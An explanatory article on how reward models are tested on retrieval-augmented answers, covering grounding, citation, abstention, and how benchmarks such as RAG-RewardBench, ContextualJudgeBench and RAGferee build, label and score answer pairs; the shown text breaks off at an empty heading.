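# Evaluating reward models on retrieval-augmented answers, grounding and citation quality

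## What must a reward model judge when an answer is built on retrieved documents?

Language models answer many questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search system finds relevant documents, software places them in the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them, often with citations. A reward model is a separate model that scores or compares answers as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use its scores to train the answering model or to pick the best of several candidate answers.

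Retrieved documents give a reward model more to check. A fluent, well-organised answer may contain a claim that no document supports, or a citation to a page about something else. The documents may contradict each other or not contain the answer. Since late 2024 researchers have built tests for these cases, because a reward model that gives high scores to unsupported or wrongly cited answers will train the answering model to write more of them.

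### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever converted each question into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and fetched the passages whose vectors matched it best. The system then joined the question to the retrieved text and passed both to a generator, the language model that writes the answer.

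Later systems do the same with longer texts. A typical prompt lists several numbered documents, then the question, with an instruction to answer from the documents. Developers who want citations also instruct the model to attach a document number to its factual statements, sometimes with a quoted fragment.

The generator can give answers that aren't in the retrieved documents. On one set of factual questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, using facts the generator had learned in its earlier training. Anyone who trains or tests a reward model for this setting first has to decide whether to reward a correct answer that the documents don't support.

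### What a reward model does with an answer

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a general test suite for reward models, describes how these models are usually trained and used. Developers copy a language model and train the copy on preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an optimiser then adjusts the answering model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

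Best-of-N uses the same scores without further training the answering model. The system generates N answers to one question, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. This finds good answers that a single attempt would have missed, but it also selects for the reward model's mistakes. If one candidate in 64 makes a confident, unsupported claim and the reward model overrates it enough to rank it first, the user sees that answer.

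Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RewardBench*, sort reward models into discriminative, generative and implicit ones. A discriminative reward model reads a prompt with one answer and returns a number. The higher number wins. Its training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

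Here r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the labelled pairs. A pair ranked correctly by one point adds 0.31 to the loss, while a pair ranked wrongly by one point adds 1.31, so wrongly ranked pairs affect the model most. The formula has no term for accuracy or support, so the score reflects whatever tended to separate chosen from rejected answers in the training pairs, whether that was sound evidence or a confident tone.

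A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that reads two answers and writes which is better, sometimes with its reasons. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of such judges, also distinguishes comparing two answers from scoring each one alone. A developer can tell a judge in its prompt to put support from the documents ahead of completeness, whereas a discriminative model normally needs new training pairs to make that change.

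An implicit reward model is a language model whose own probabilities for two answers serve as a preference between them. The idea comes from direct preference optimisation, a training method that works on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where π is the trained model's probability for the answer, π_ref is the probability under the model before this training, and β is a constant. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the two answers share one. What remains is a comparison of how far training raised or lowered the probability of each answer. Jin and colleagues use a simpler version and compare the model's probabilities for the two answers directly.

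### WebGPT and GopherCite

Reward models for sourced answers existed before there were tests for them. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web, collect quoted passages and write an answer with references. People compared about 21,500 pairs of answers and were asked to judge relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy references. Roughly 16,000 of those comparisons were used to train the final reward models. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a GPT-3 model, people preferred that answer to a single attempt by the same GPT-3 model 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues required references because labellers find it much easier to check a claim against a few passages than to establish whether it is true, and they agree with each other more often when they do so. *WebGPT* also notes that this procedure rewards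 a model for picking references that labellers will find convincing, even where those references misrepresent the wider evidence.

GopherCite, a DeepMind system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), places a word-for-word quotation beside its claim. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a sensible reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to verify the whole answer. They also chose the better of two answers, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters learned from 33,242 of these comparisons. On 115 short factual questions, using this model to pick the best of 64 candidates raised the share of answers that were both plausible and supported from 50.4% to 80.0%. The sample is small, but the gain of nearly 30 points is far larger than the margins of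 six to eight points on each figure.

GopherCite also used these scores to abstain, returning "I don't know" when the score fell below a fixed threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the factual questions, more than 90% of its answers passed. This is a little surprising, because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so the overall level can vary from one question to the next. But the reward model was also trained to predict whether a single answer was plausible and supported, which may have helped make its scores comparable across questions.

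We can draw only limited conclusions about later systems from these results, because the GopherCite reward model received the question, the answer and the quotation, but never the full documents. Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as the human raters. It could learn to detect when a quotation fails to support a claim, but not when the next paragraph withdrew the quoted statement or another search result contradicted it.

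An answer can be supported by its source and still be false. GopherCite showed no improvement in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its raters had instructions to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, but raters who didn't know could judge only from the quotation. WebGPT did better on the same questions, with 75% of its answers true. It still affirmed in one case that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and Nakano and colleagues traced such errors to unreliable sources.

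### Faithfulness is not correctness

An answer is faithful, or grounded, when the supplied documents support every factual statement in it. It is correct when it is true of the world, whatever the documents contain. An answer can have either property without the other.

Suppose someone asks when the town library in Ostrey opened. The true date is 14 May 1932. The search step returns two documents. Document 1, from the council archive, reads, "The town library opened in May 1932." Document 2, from a travel blog, reads, "Ostrey's library, which opened in 1952, stands beside the market." The system produces five candidate answers.

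| Answer | Text | Document cited | True? | Support in the documents? | Does the cited document support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The library opened in May 1932. | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | The library opened on 14 May 1932. | None | Yes | No, the day is missing | No citation |
| C | The library opened in May 1932. | 2 | Yes | Yes, in Document 1 | No |
| D | The library opened in 1952. | 2 | No | Yes, in Document 2 | Yes |
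| E | The documents do not contain enough evidence to answer. | None | No date given | No date to support | No citation |

Someone who cares only about correctness ranks A, B and C highest, with B perhaps slightly ahead because it is more precise. E comes next because it misleads nobody about the date, and D comes last. Someone who cares only about faithfulness accepts A, C and D equally and marks B down because the documents don't support the day it gives. The definition of faithfulness alone does not determine where E ranks, because E gives no date to check. That requires another rule for when declining to answer is right, and the natural rule puts E below A here because Document 1 answers the question.

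Judging the answers by their citations ranks them differently. Answer C makes a supported claim but cites the wrong page, which gives a different date. A rule that checks only whether each cited document supports its sentence passes A and D and fails C, so it ranks a false answer above a true one.

Everyone can agree on A, but the other cases are disputed, especially how to rank B against D. A hospital or law firm that has vetted its own documents may want a strict penalty for B, because its staff cannot trace the extra detail to anything on file. For a search engine that draws on the open web, D is the greater concern. The two main test sets handle this differently. RAG-RewardBench prefers the truthful answer in pairs where it plants a false document. ContextualJudgeBench, which Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Does Context Matter?*, treats the supplied text as the gold standard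 and ranks answers by it.

There is a good argument for making faithfulness the main target, because a reward model can check support by reading, while truth may depend on facts it never learned or on events after its training ended. The user can also verify a faithful answer. However, a faithful answer repeats any errors in the documents it relies on, now with a citation attached. Training on correctness alone has the opposite fault, since it teaches a model that it needs no source for facts it remembers well, which is dangerous when the memory is wrong.

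Researchers use "faithfulness" in different ways. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), an audit of automatic scorers for source support, uses it much as above and distinguishes it from factual correctness. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct when the document supports the statement, and faithful only when the model relied on that document to write it. If a model writes a sentence from memory and then attaches a document that happens to support it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The study found that up to 57% of citations lacked this kind of faithfulness. A reward model that reads only the documents and the finished answer cannot detect the problem, because the answer looks the same whether or not the model relied on the document.

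### Why short chat prompts miss these cases

If Document 1 is removed and the five answers stay the same, D is the only dated answer with any support, and A becomes a true statement that cites a missing document. If both documents instead concern the market and never mention the library, E becomes the right response for anyone who wants faithfulness, though A, B and C remain true. The best answer has changed twice, while the wording of the answers has not changed. A reward model that scores answers on tone, detail and general plausibility would rank them much the same for all three sets of documents.

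General tests seldom require a reward model to judge an answer against documents. RewardBench covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, and in most of its pairs the label depends only on the question and the two answers. For example, one program has a bug, or one reply addresses a slightly different question. Its refusal pairs depend on whether a request is dangerous, not on whether documents contain enough evidence to answer it, so a good score on them does not show that a reward model can recognise an unanswerable question. The older preference data that RewardBench counts at half weight come somewhat closer, since they include summaries of a supplied text, but their labels record which summary people liked better overall.

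Small differences in substance can mislead reward models even when prompts are short. In the 2024 results, Starling-RM-34B, a discriminative model, scored 96.9% on ordinary chat pairs but 31.3% on pairs where the rejected answer came from a closely related prompt, below the 50% expected from guessing. A claim that differs from its source by one date poses a similar problem, with far more text around it.

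A reward model has much more to read when an answer is built on retrieved documents. Jin and colleagues give the average prompt length in RewardBench as 47. In their own test, the averages for the 22 subsets range from 685 to 6,435 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 19 subsets average more than 1,000. The overall average, weighted by the number of pairs, is about 2,240. The label may depend on a single sentence in that text. Xu and colleagues found that judges generally became less accurate as the supplied text grew longer, and that GPT-4o lost more accuracy than o1, the stronger model. Both models date from 2024.

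A low score on a harder general test, with questions on subjects such as mathematics or safety, reveals little about whether a reward model compares a claim with the document behind it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports scores about 20 points lower on average than on the original, which shows that the first version had become too easy. Testing whether a reward model checks claims against documents requires pairs of answers whose labels depend on those documents, and someone has to read the documents before labelling the pairs. Jin and colleagues judged this reading too slow and too unreliable for human annotators at scale, and gave most of it to language models.

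## How are the test pairs made, and who decides which answer is better?

The two answers in a test pair may come from models answering as well as they can, or from a model told to make a particular mistake. People or other language models can judge which answer is better, or the label can follow from how the pair was made, since an answer that a model was told to get wrong should be the worse one. These choices affect which reward models look good. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) tested two groups of reward models on both main test sets, and a different group scored higher on each.

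### RAG-RewardBench: ordinary answers, scored by four models

Jin and colleagues drew questions from 18 existing datasets and divided them into six subsets, each with its own criterion for the better answer. Some datasets supply more than one subset, so the 18 datasets produce 22 groups of pairs. The lengths below are averages weighted by group size.

| Subset | Pairs | Sources of the questions | The better answer should | Mean tokens, chosen / rejected |
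|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 262 | Seven datasets, including biomedical, expert and time-sensitive questions | be useful, accurate and faithful to the documents | 245 / 265 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 306 | HotpotQA, MuSiQue, MultiHop-RAG | combine evidence from several documents without logical errors | 166 / 240 |
| Citation | 361 | ASQA, ELI5, RobustQA (science and technology) | cite precisely, sentence by sentence, with nothing missing or superfluous | 503 / 439 |
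| Harmlessness | 155 | XSTest and a purpose-built privacy set | keep harmful content and private data out of the reply | 126 / 208 |
| Abstention | 217 | Natural Questions, PopQA, CRAG | decline when the documents lack the evidence | 92 / 103 |
| Conflict | 184 | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA | give the true answer despite false documents | 170 / 177 |

Jin and colleagues fetched documents with six retrievers. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question, DPR, E5, BGE and GTR compare vectors, and Google Search searches the web. For the abstention subset, they selected questions whose documents did not contain enough information. They also included 53 questions from CRAG that rest on a false premise. These test something slightly different, because the best reply to a false premise is often to correct it rather than abstain. For the conflict subset, they had GPT-4o write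 documents that stated a false answer and put these in the prompt with the genuine ones.

The answers came from 24 language models, ranging from small open models with 3 billion parameters to 2024 commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Under the usual prompt, the models had to answer in detail from the references and leave out unsupported details. For the citation subset, they had to add footnotes, each with a document number and a word-for-word fragment, and could cite at most two references per sentence. They were also invited to add personal insights or connections between the cited passages. This can conflict with faithfulness, because a connecting remark often has no source.

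Four commercial models then scored the answers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They worked from written guidelines that covered qualities such as correctness, faithfulness and logical consistency. In the citation subset they marked each answer from one to five on five separate qualities, namely clarity, accuracy, and the appropriateness, correctness and granularity of the citations. (Granularity is how narrowly a citation points to the supporting text.)

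Jin and colleagues dropped prompts where the four models had low agreement on the answers. They averaged the four scores for each remaining answer and kept two answers as a pair when their averages differed by between one and two points. For example, an answer with scores of 4, 4, 5 and 4 averages 4.25, and one with scores of 3, 3, 2 and 3 averages 2.75. The gap of 1.5 makes them a pair. An answer that averages 3.75 is too close to the first one to pair with it, and one that averages 1.5 is too obviously worse. This left 1,485 pairs.

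The one-to-two-point rule is a reasonable way to control difficulty. When Jin and colleagues widened the gap, discriminative and implicit reward models found the better answer more easily, so the scores track something that reward models also respond to. It is less certain that this is the quality the subset is named for. Jin and colleagues do not explain how they combined the five marks for citation answers. If they took a plain average, an answer with the lowest possible mark for citation correctness and full marks elsewhere would lose four points on one of the five scales and score only 0.8 points below a faultless answer. That is less than the one-point minimum, so the two could not have been paired. Every citation pair would have to differ in at least two qualities, and one or both could be clarity or accuracy.

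### ContextualJudgeBench: an order of criteria

Xu and colleagues start from a difficulty with separate scores. Many automatic evaluators give an answer one mark for faithfulness and another for relevance. If the first answer wins on faithfulness and the second on relevance, the marks alone do not determine which is better. Their solution is to compare answers on four criteria in a fixed order:

1. **Refusal.** If one answer declines and the other does not, declining wins when the documents lack the necessary information, and answering wins when they contain it.
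2. **Faithfulness.** If both answers attempt the question, the one with better support in the documents wins.
3. **Completeness.** If they are equally faithful, the one that covers more of the essential information wins.
4. **Conciseness.** If they are equally complete, the one with less unnecessary material wins, even if the extra material is true.

Each criterion matters only if the answers tie on the earlier ones. For the library in Ostrey, answer A ("May 1932", citing the council archive) beats E, which declines to answer, on the first criterion, and B, which adds an undocumented day, on the second. No rule favors A over D, which repeats the false date from the travel blog, because each is faithful to one of the documents. A might win on completeness because it gives a month, but that has nothing to do with whether it is true. A also ties with C, which has the right date and the wrong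 citation, because none of the four criteria concerns citations. ContextualJudgeBench omits both of these cases, which RAG-RewardBench covers.

The order produces eight groups of pairs, which Xu and colleagues call splits. Five use questions and three use summaries of a supplied text. Summaries have no refusal split because a model rarely has reason to decline when the user provides both the text and the instruction.

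| Split | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mean tokens, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 250 | Supplied with the source dataset | Refusal that a model wrote | 108 / 95 |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 250 | Refusal that a model wrote | Answer that a model invented | 64 / 63 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 250 | Supplied with the dataset, or faithful according to annotators | Unfaithful by instruction, or according to annotators | 99 / 101 |
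| Faithfulness, summaries | 250 | Higher faithfulness score from annotators | Lower faithfulness score | 97 / 91 |
| Completeness, questions | 250 | Supplied with the dataset, or with nothing missing according to annotators | Edited to lose information, or incomplete according to annotators | 98 / 113 |
| Completeness, summaries | 251 | Faithful, with a higher completeness score | Faithful, with a lower completeness score | 93 / 89 |
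| Conciseness, questions | 255 | Supplied with the dataset, or free of padding according to annotators | Edited to add quotations, or padded according to annotators | 116 / 281 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 244 | Faithful and complete, with a higher conciseness score | Faithful and complete, with a lower conciseness score | 77 / 118 |

The 2,000 pairs use 1,537 different texts, mostly in English, with an average length of 1,048 tokens. Most of the texts come from Wikipedia, search results, a technical question-and-answer site and news. The summaries account for 745 pairs, so more than a third of the set involves no search step. These pairs still test whether a judge can compare an answer with a text, but the user chose the text, so it comes without the irrelevant results that a retriever brings in.

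Xu and colleagues made these pairs in three ways. The first was to reuse human annotations from earlier datasets such as QA-Feedback and RAGTruth, in which people had marked errors in model answers, sometimes sentence by sentence. Xu and colleagues picked two answers to the same question that differed clearly on one criterion. For the later criteria, they first removed answers that failed the earlier ones. Both summaries in a completeness pair therefore have full marks for faithfulness, and both in a conciseness pair have full marks for faithfulness and completeness.

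In the second route, a language model writes a new answer with a chosen defect. Under one prompt, it must write a refusal that names specific missing information, even if the documents answer the question, and it cannot give a vague reply such as "I don't know". These refusals are the rejected answers for the answerable split. Under another prompt, the model must give a specific answer to a question the documents cannot settle, without admitting that it doesn't know. Under a third, it sees a faithful answer and must write an unfaithful one, which may still be correct, so the set can include answers that are true but unsupported.

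The third method is to edit a good answer. To make an answer less complete, a model removes the material drawn from one or more cited passages and expands on the others to keep the length similar. To make an answer less concise, the model inserts direct quotations from the documents while keeping the original content.

### RAGferee: losing the documents that held the answer

Coman and colleagues used MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions, to build pairs for training reward models. Each question comes with ten short passages, and labels mark the ones that contributed to the answer. About 38% of the roughly 800,000 questions were already labeled "No Answer Present". Coman and colleagues discarded these as too easy because they wanted unanswerable questions whose documents look promising.

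Coman and colleagues got the unanswerable questions from gaps in the data. Each passage has a web address, which they used to look for the full page in a separate collection of about 10 million documents. If the page was missing for any passage that contributed to the answer, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. They relabelled about 29% of the 500,000 questions that remained. The other documents for such a question are often on the right subject, since the original search returned them too, but at least one source of the answer is missing. This resembles a real search that returns four pages about a medicine but not the one with the dose.

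The rule is weak because it requires only one contributing page to be missing. If two passages contained the answer and one survives, the question may still be answerable. The surviving documents are also full pages, whereas the original labels covered only short passages, so the answer may appear further down a page whose passage did not contribute. Either way, the label would count against a correct and well-supported answer. Coman and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens.

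DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, tidied the wording of each question and classified it by subject, difficulty, how well known the topic is and how quickly the answer changes. Coman and colleagues then favoured rare types when sampling the questions. Simple questions fell from 66% of the collection to 25% of the final set, while questions that need several steps rose from 1.2% to 8.1%. Fifteen open models answered the sampled questions, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled each answer on three points: whether it addressed the question, whether the documents supported it, and whether it declined appropriately.

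Coman and colleagues used simple rules to turn these labels into pairs. For an answerable question, the chosen answer has to address the question and have support in the documents. The rejected answer either doesn't address the question or addresses it without support. For an unanswerable question, the chosen answer declines and the rejected one tries to answer. This produced about 5,000 pairs, 10% of them for unanswerable questions. They used 4,000 for training and split the rest equally between development and testing.

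The sampling procedure also limited how often any one model could appear on either side. Each time it picked a model's answer as chosen or rejected, it cut that model's weight for the same role by 10%. Without this step, a strong model would write most of the chosen answers, and a reward model could learn to recognise its style. The balance is good but not perfect. For example, the largest OLMo model wrote 6.1% of the chosen answers and 8.7% of the rejected ones.

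### What each route controls, and what it lets in

The main argument for using ordinary answers is that they contain the mistakes models actually make. But two ordinary answers differ in many ways at once. One pair that Jin and colleagues print is about the rank Hugh H. Goodwin held in the United States Navy. Both answers correctly give Vice Admiral, but the chosen answer, from a Mistral model, adds a numbered list of eight ranks from Ensign upwards, while the rejected answer, from GPT-4o, is a single short paragraph. A reward model might score the chosen answer higher because it uses the document in detail, or just because it contains a list.

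Differences in answer length can distort the scores on a subset. Jin and colleagues report no significant difference in length between chosen and rejected answers, and the averages over the whole set are close, at roughly 250 and 260 tokens. But chosen answers are about 30% shorter than rejected ones in the multi-hop reasoning subset and about 15% longer in the citation subset. A reward model that favors long answers would therefore lose points on reasoning and gain them on citation, even if it could check both equally well.

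One advantage of reusing human annotations is that people found the errors. Reuse also let Xu and colleagues hold the earlier criteria constant, which Jin and colleagues could not do with a single average score. However, researchers are limited to what the original annotators covered, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and the pairs are still ordinary answers that differ in wording and style. In the summary faithfulness split, a chosen answer needs a faithfulness score of only 0.75 if the other answer scores lower, so the "faithful" answer may itself contain an unsupported claim.

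When researchers ask a model to write an answer with a particular defect, they know in advance which defect to expect. This helps with faithfulness, because unsupported claims can be hard to find in ordinary answers. But it also means that the two answers come from different kinds of author. In four of the five question splits of ContextualJudgeBench, the constructed pairs match an answer from the source dataset with a rejected answer that a language model wrote or rewrote. A reward model that could recognise the language model's writing habits would do well on these pairs without checking the answers against the documents.

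Xu and colleagues control for style best in their refusal splits. They use the same prompt to generate refusals for both the answerable and unanswerable splits, and these refusals tend to sound alike ("Although the context mentions... it lacks..."). Refusing is wrong in the answerable split and right in the unanswerable one, so a reward model that always favours that style scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Comparing the two scores reveals the bias. The other constructed splits have no matching split that would allow this check.

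The editing prompts that Xu and colleagues use change more than one thing about an answer, although an edit could remove a single fact and leave the rest identical. The model is instructed to give the edited answer its own structure and, for incomplete answers, to fill the space with unnecessary or redundant detail. The edited answer is then both less complete and less concise, so a judge that penalizes padding can pick the right answer without detecting that anything is missing.

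The conciseness edits leave a more obvious trace in answer length. The prompt limits the additions to 50 words, but across the whole split, which includes human-annotated pairs, rejected answers average 281 tokens and chosen ones 116. Some difference is unavoidable when testing conciseness, but with a gap this large, a rule that always picks the shorter answer would probably do very well without using the question or the documents.

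RAGferee falls between these methods. It uses ordinary answers rather than asking a model to write bad ones, and it pairs an answer that passed a named check with one that failed it. This makes the reason for the label clearer than an average score does. The two answers may still differ in other ways, though, and some rejected answers don't address the question, which a reward model can often detect from the question and answer alone.

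Removing the documents directly tests whether the labels depend on them. When Coman and colleagues did this with RAG-RewardBench, four general-purpose discriminative reward models lost only three to five points and still scored between 64% and 70%, where guessing gives 50%. The small loss could mean that these models hardly used the documents in the first place, but that would not explain why they still beat guessing. Their remaining scores show that the question and the two answers are often enough to predict the label.

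Coman and colleagues blame the way Jin and colleagues generated and selected the pairs. Coman's group had a reason to look for faults, because its own reward models had done badly on this set, but the result is hard to dismiss. Part of it has a harmless explanation. In the conflict subset the better answer is the true one, so a reward model that has learned the relevant fact, such as the name of Britain's highest mountain, can choose correctly without the documents. Rewarding true answers makes sense for a search engine, but it tests knowledge more than reading. In the citation and reasoning subsets, the label should depend on what the documents contain, so a good score without them is more worrying.

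### How far can the labels be trusted?

The labels in RAG-RewardBench come from four language models. Jin and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.79 between the models' scores. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no linear relation.) This is respectable, but they calculated it after dropping the prompts on which the models disagreed, so the figure partly reflects the filtering. The filtering may also have removed the most interesting cases. A good reward model should catch unsupported claims that only one of the four models recognises, but a prompt with several such claims is likely to be dropped because the models disagree.

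Models can agree and still be wrong, especially when two of the four come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes. Jin and colleagues therefore had a graduate-level annotator label 50 pairs from each subset, 300 in all. The annotator's labels had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' labels. The correlation was highest for harmlessness (0.92) and helpfulness (0.88), lower for abstention (0.84) and conflict (0.83), and lowest for citation (0.78) and multi-hop reasoning (0.74).

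Jin and colleagues report the agreement between the annotator and the models as a correlation, which is an odd measure for a choice between two answers, and do not give the share of pairs on which the two agreed. If the annotator and the models each chose one answer per pair, and each chose the first and second answers equally often, a correlation of r means that they agreed on (1 + r)/2 of the pairs. Under those assumptions, 0.84 corresponds to 92% agreement, 0.78 to 89% and 0.74 to 87%. A reward model that matched the annotator perfectly would then score only about 89% on the citation pairs, because it would be marked wrong wherever the annotator disagreed with the label.

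With 50 pairs per subset, each of these percentages has a margin of error of roughly five to nine points, so the ranking of the subsets is uncertain. If the ranking holds, the labels are least reliable in the two largest subsets, citation and multi-hop reasoning, which together contain 45% of the pairs.

Another problem with using a person as the standard is that the annotator faced the same long prompts that had led Jin and colleagues to use language models. In a multi-hop question with 2,000 tokens of documents, a disagreement could easily be the annotator's mistake, and Jin and colleagues don't report how often two people would agree.

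The four labelling models each wrote some of the candidate answers, and all four were later among the 45 reward models tested. In the six pairs that Jin and colleagues print, labelling models wrote three of the chosen answers and one of the rejected ones. Six pairs are far too few to show a bias, but they do show that models sometimes scored their own answers. Because the four scores are averaged, a model that gives its own answer an extra point raises the average by only a quarter of a point. That can push a borderline pair over the one-point minimum, but it cannot create a pair from two otherwise equal answers.

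The labelling models did not do especially well when tested, even though they had helped to set the labels. When Jin and colleagues showed them the pairs directly, with a general instruction to choose the better answer and give no reasons, they agreed with the labels only 60% to 69% of the time. To produce the labels, the same models had scored the answers under detailed guidelines, and their verdicts were combined. Either the guidelines and the averaging made a large difference, or the models' judgements of these pairs are not very stable, or both. The published checks cannot separate these explanations.

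The labels in ContextualJudgeBench depend less on anyone's overall opinion, because in many pairs a model was instructed to make one answer worse. Those labels are correct only if the model followed the instruction and the other answer is sound. Xu and colleagues checked the question pairs for faithfulness by hand, but they report no agreement or error rate and describe no such review for the other splits.

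Some of the pairs Coman and colleagues reprint suggest that a wider review would have been worthwhile. In one from the unanswerable split, the question is what "mTOR" stands for, and the document never mentions it. The chosen answer correctly declines, but then gives the answer from memory by explaining that the document would need to cover "the mechanistic target of rapamycin", which is what the letters stand for. In a summary pair about a city council, the chosen summary links an engineering contract to "continued tenant protections", a connection nobody makes in the transcript. The rejected summary is worse because it invents a whole procedure for reviewing rents, so the label is right as a comparison, but neither summary is faithful.

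One completeness pair is more doubtful. The question asks which war was taking place in *Wonder Woman*. The chosen answer discusses the television series and the comic book and mentions only the Second World War. The rejected answer correctly says that the 2017 film takes place in the First World War, but then muddles the dates of the comic. Many people who asked that question would prefer the rejected answer despite its errors. A few examples cannot establish an error rate for 2,000 pairs, but they are a reason to be cautious about small differences between reward models.

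RAGferee does the least to check its labels. DeepSeek-V3 classified both the questions and the answers, and Coman and colleagues did not compare its labels with human judgements. They acknowledge this and suggest that using several labelling models would reduce the risk of bias. These pairs are used for training rather than testing, so a reward model will learn any mistakes in them.

### What a fixed order settles, and what it assumes

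Ranking by fixed criteria is useful mainly because everyone knows why an answer is supposed to win. If a judge fails on the completeness split, a developer can check how it handles missing information. A developer who doesn't care about brevity can ignore the conciseness splits. Developers can't separate the qualities this way in an average score from four models, because each model's score already weighs them and combines them into one number.

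For the Goodwin pair, the judges in RAG-RewardBench preferred the answer with eight ranks, which is somewhat reasonable because the prompt asked for detail. Under the order that Xu and colleagues use, the short answer would probably win on conciseness, since both answers give the rank and neither is obviously more faithful. Because the rules differ, the same choice by a reward model could be marked right on one test set and wrong on the other.

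The order also makes assumptions about what users want, the largest being that the documents deserve complete trust. Xu and colleagues justify putting refusal and faithfulness first with evidence from business, including a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 63% of respondents called inaccuracy the greatest risk in their organisation's use of generative AI. But inaccuracy and unfaithfulness are different faults, and the survey describes organisations' worries, which may differ from those of a member of the public asking a question.

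A pair from the faithfulness split shows the drawback of preferring answers that stick to the documents. The user asks how evolution occurs and how the first living things came about, but the documents deal almost entirely with the second question. The chosen answer sticks to them and barely touches on how evolution works. The rejected answer explains inherited traits and new species, standard biology that the documents do not contain, and then also covers the origin of life. A company that needs a source for every statement would want the chosen answer, but a student would probably learn more from the rejected one.

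Another assumption is that no gain on a later criterion can make up for even a small loss on an earlier one. A thorough answer with one trivial unsupported detail loses to a faithful answer that leaves out half of what the user needs. Few people judge answers this strictly in ordinary life, although it may be the right rule for a law firm. ContextualJudgeBench doesn't really test whether judges follow this rule, because Xu and colleagues built each split around one criterion and did not deliberately set two criteria against each other. A good score shows that a judge can recognise each defect, but it is much less informative about which answer the judge would prefer when each has a different defect.

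RAG-RewardBench also makes assumptions about users, though less explicitly. Jin and colleagues state that users prefer precise citations to lengthy ones, and an answer that declines to one that makes something up. Both claims are plausible, but Jin and colleagues did not ask users. They passed these preferences to four language models through guidelines. The human check covered 300 pairs and did not include anyone who had asked the questions.

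## How are reward models scored, and what do the totals hide?

On both test sets, a reward model gets a point for each pair in which it prefers the chosen answer. But a generative judge reads both answers in one prompt, and its verdict can change with their order. The two research groups count such changes differently, so the best totals, 78.3% on RAG-RewardBench and 55.3% on ContextualJudgeBench, are on different scales.

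### Accuracy and consistent accuracy

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the chosen answer, and guessing gives 50%. Jin and colleagues noticed that their judges favoured answers in certain positions, so they ran each judge on every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Xu and colleagues also ran both orders, as *JudgeBench* does, but their main measure is consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. Guessing gives only 25% on this measure, because the judge has a 50% chance of being right in each order.

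Suppose a judge reads each of 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the chosen answer both times for 55 pairs, only once for 25, and neither time for 20. Its consistent accuracy is 55%. Its accuracy is 67.5%, because each of the 25 order-dependent pairs counts as half correct.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
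| The judge in the example | 55 | 25 | 20 | 67.5% | 55% |
| A judge that ignores order | 65 | 0 | 35 | 65% | 65% |
| A coin toss each time | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The first two judges change rank depending on the measure. A consistent accuracy of 55% is compatible with any accuracy from 55% to 77.5%, so converting one into the other requires knowing how many verdicts depended on answer order.

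Xu and colleagues report that o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, has a consistent accuracy of 55.3% and an accuracy of 66.2% in the better of its two orders. Its accuracy in the worse order must lie between those figures, because it includes every pair that o1 judged correctly in both orders. Its average accuracy over the two orders is therefore between 60.8% and 66.2%. This average is the figure to compare with the totals on RAG-RewardBench. It is still well below 78.3%, but the gap is much smaller than the published totals suggest.

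A discriminative reward model scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect it, and its consistent accuracy always equals its accuracy in the better order. Scoring at random, it would still get 50% on consistent accuracy, twice the figure for a judge that guesses. Xu and colleagues therefore compared Skywork-Reward-27B, a discriminative model, with the judges' accuracy in their better order. Skywork-Reward-27B scored 59.3%, against 66.2% for o1. On consistent accuracy, it would have appeared to beat o1 by four points.

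The right measure depends on how a developer uses the judge. A developer who runs it once per pair, with the answers in random order, should look at accuracy. One who can run it twice per pair can discard the pairs where the two verdicts differ. In the example, this would double the compute and discard a quarter of the pairs, and the judge would be right on 73% of the remaining 75.

### The published totals

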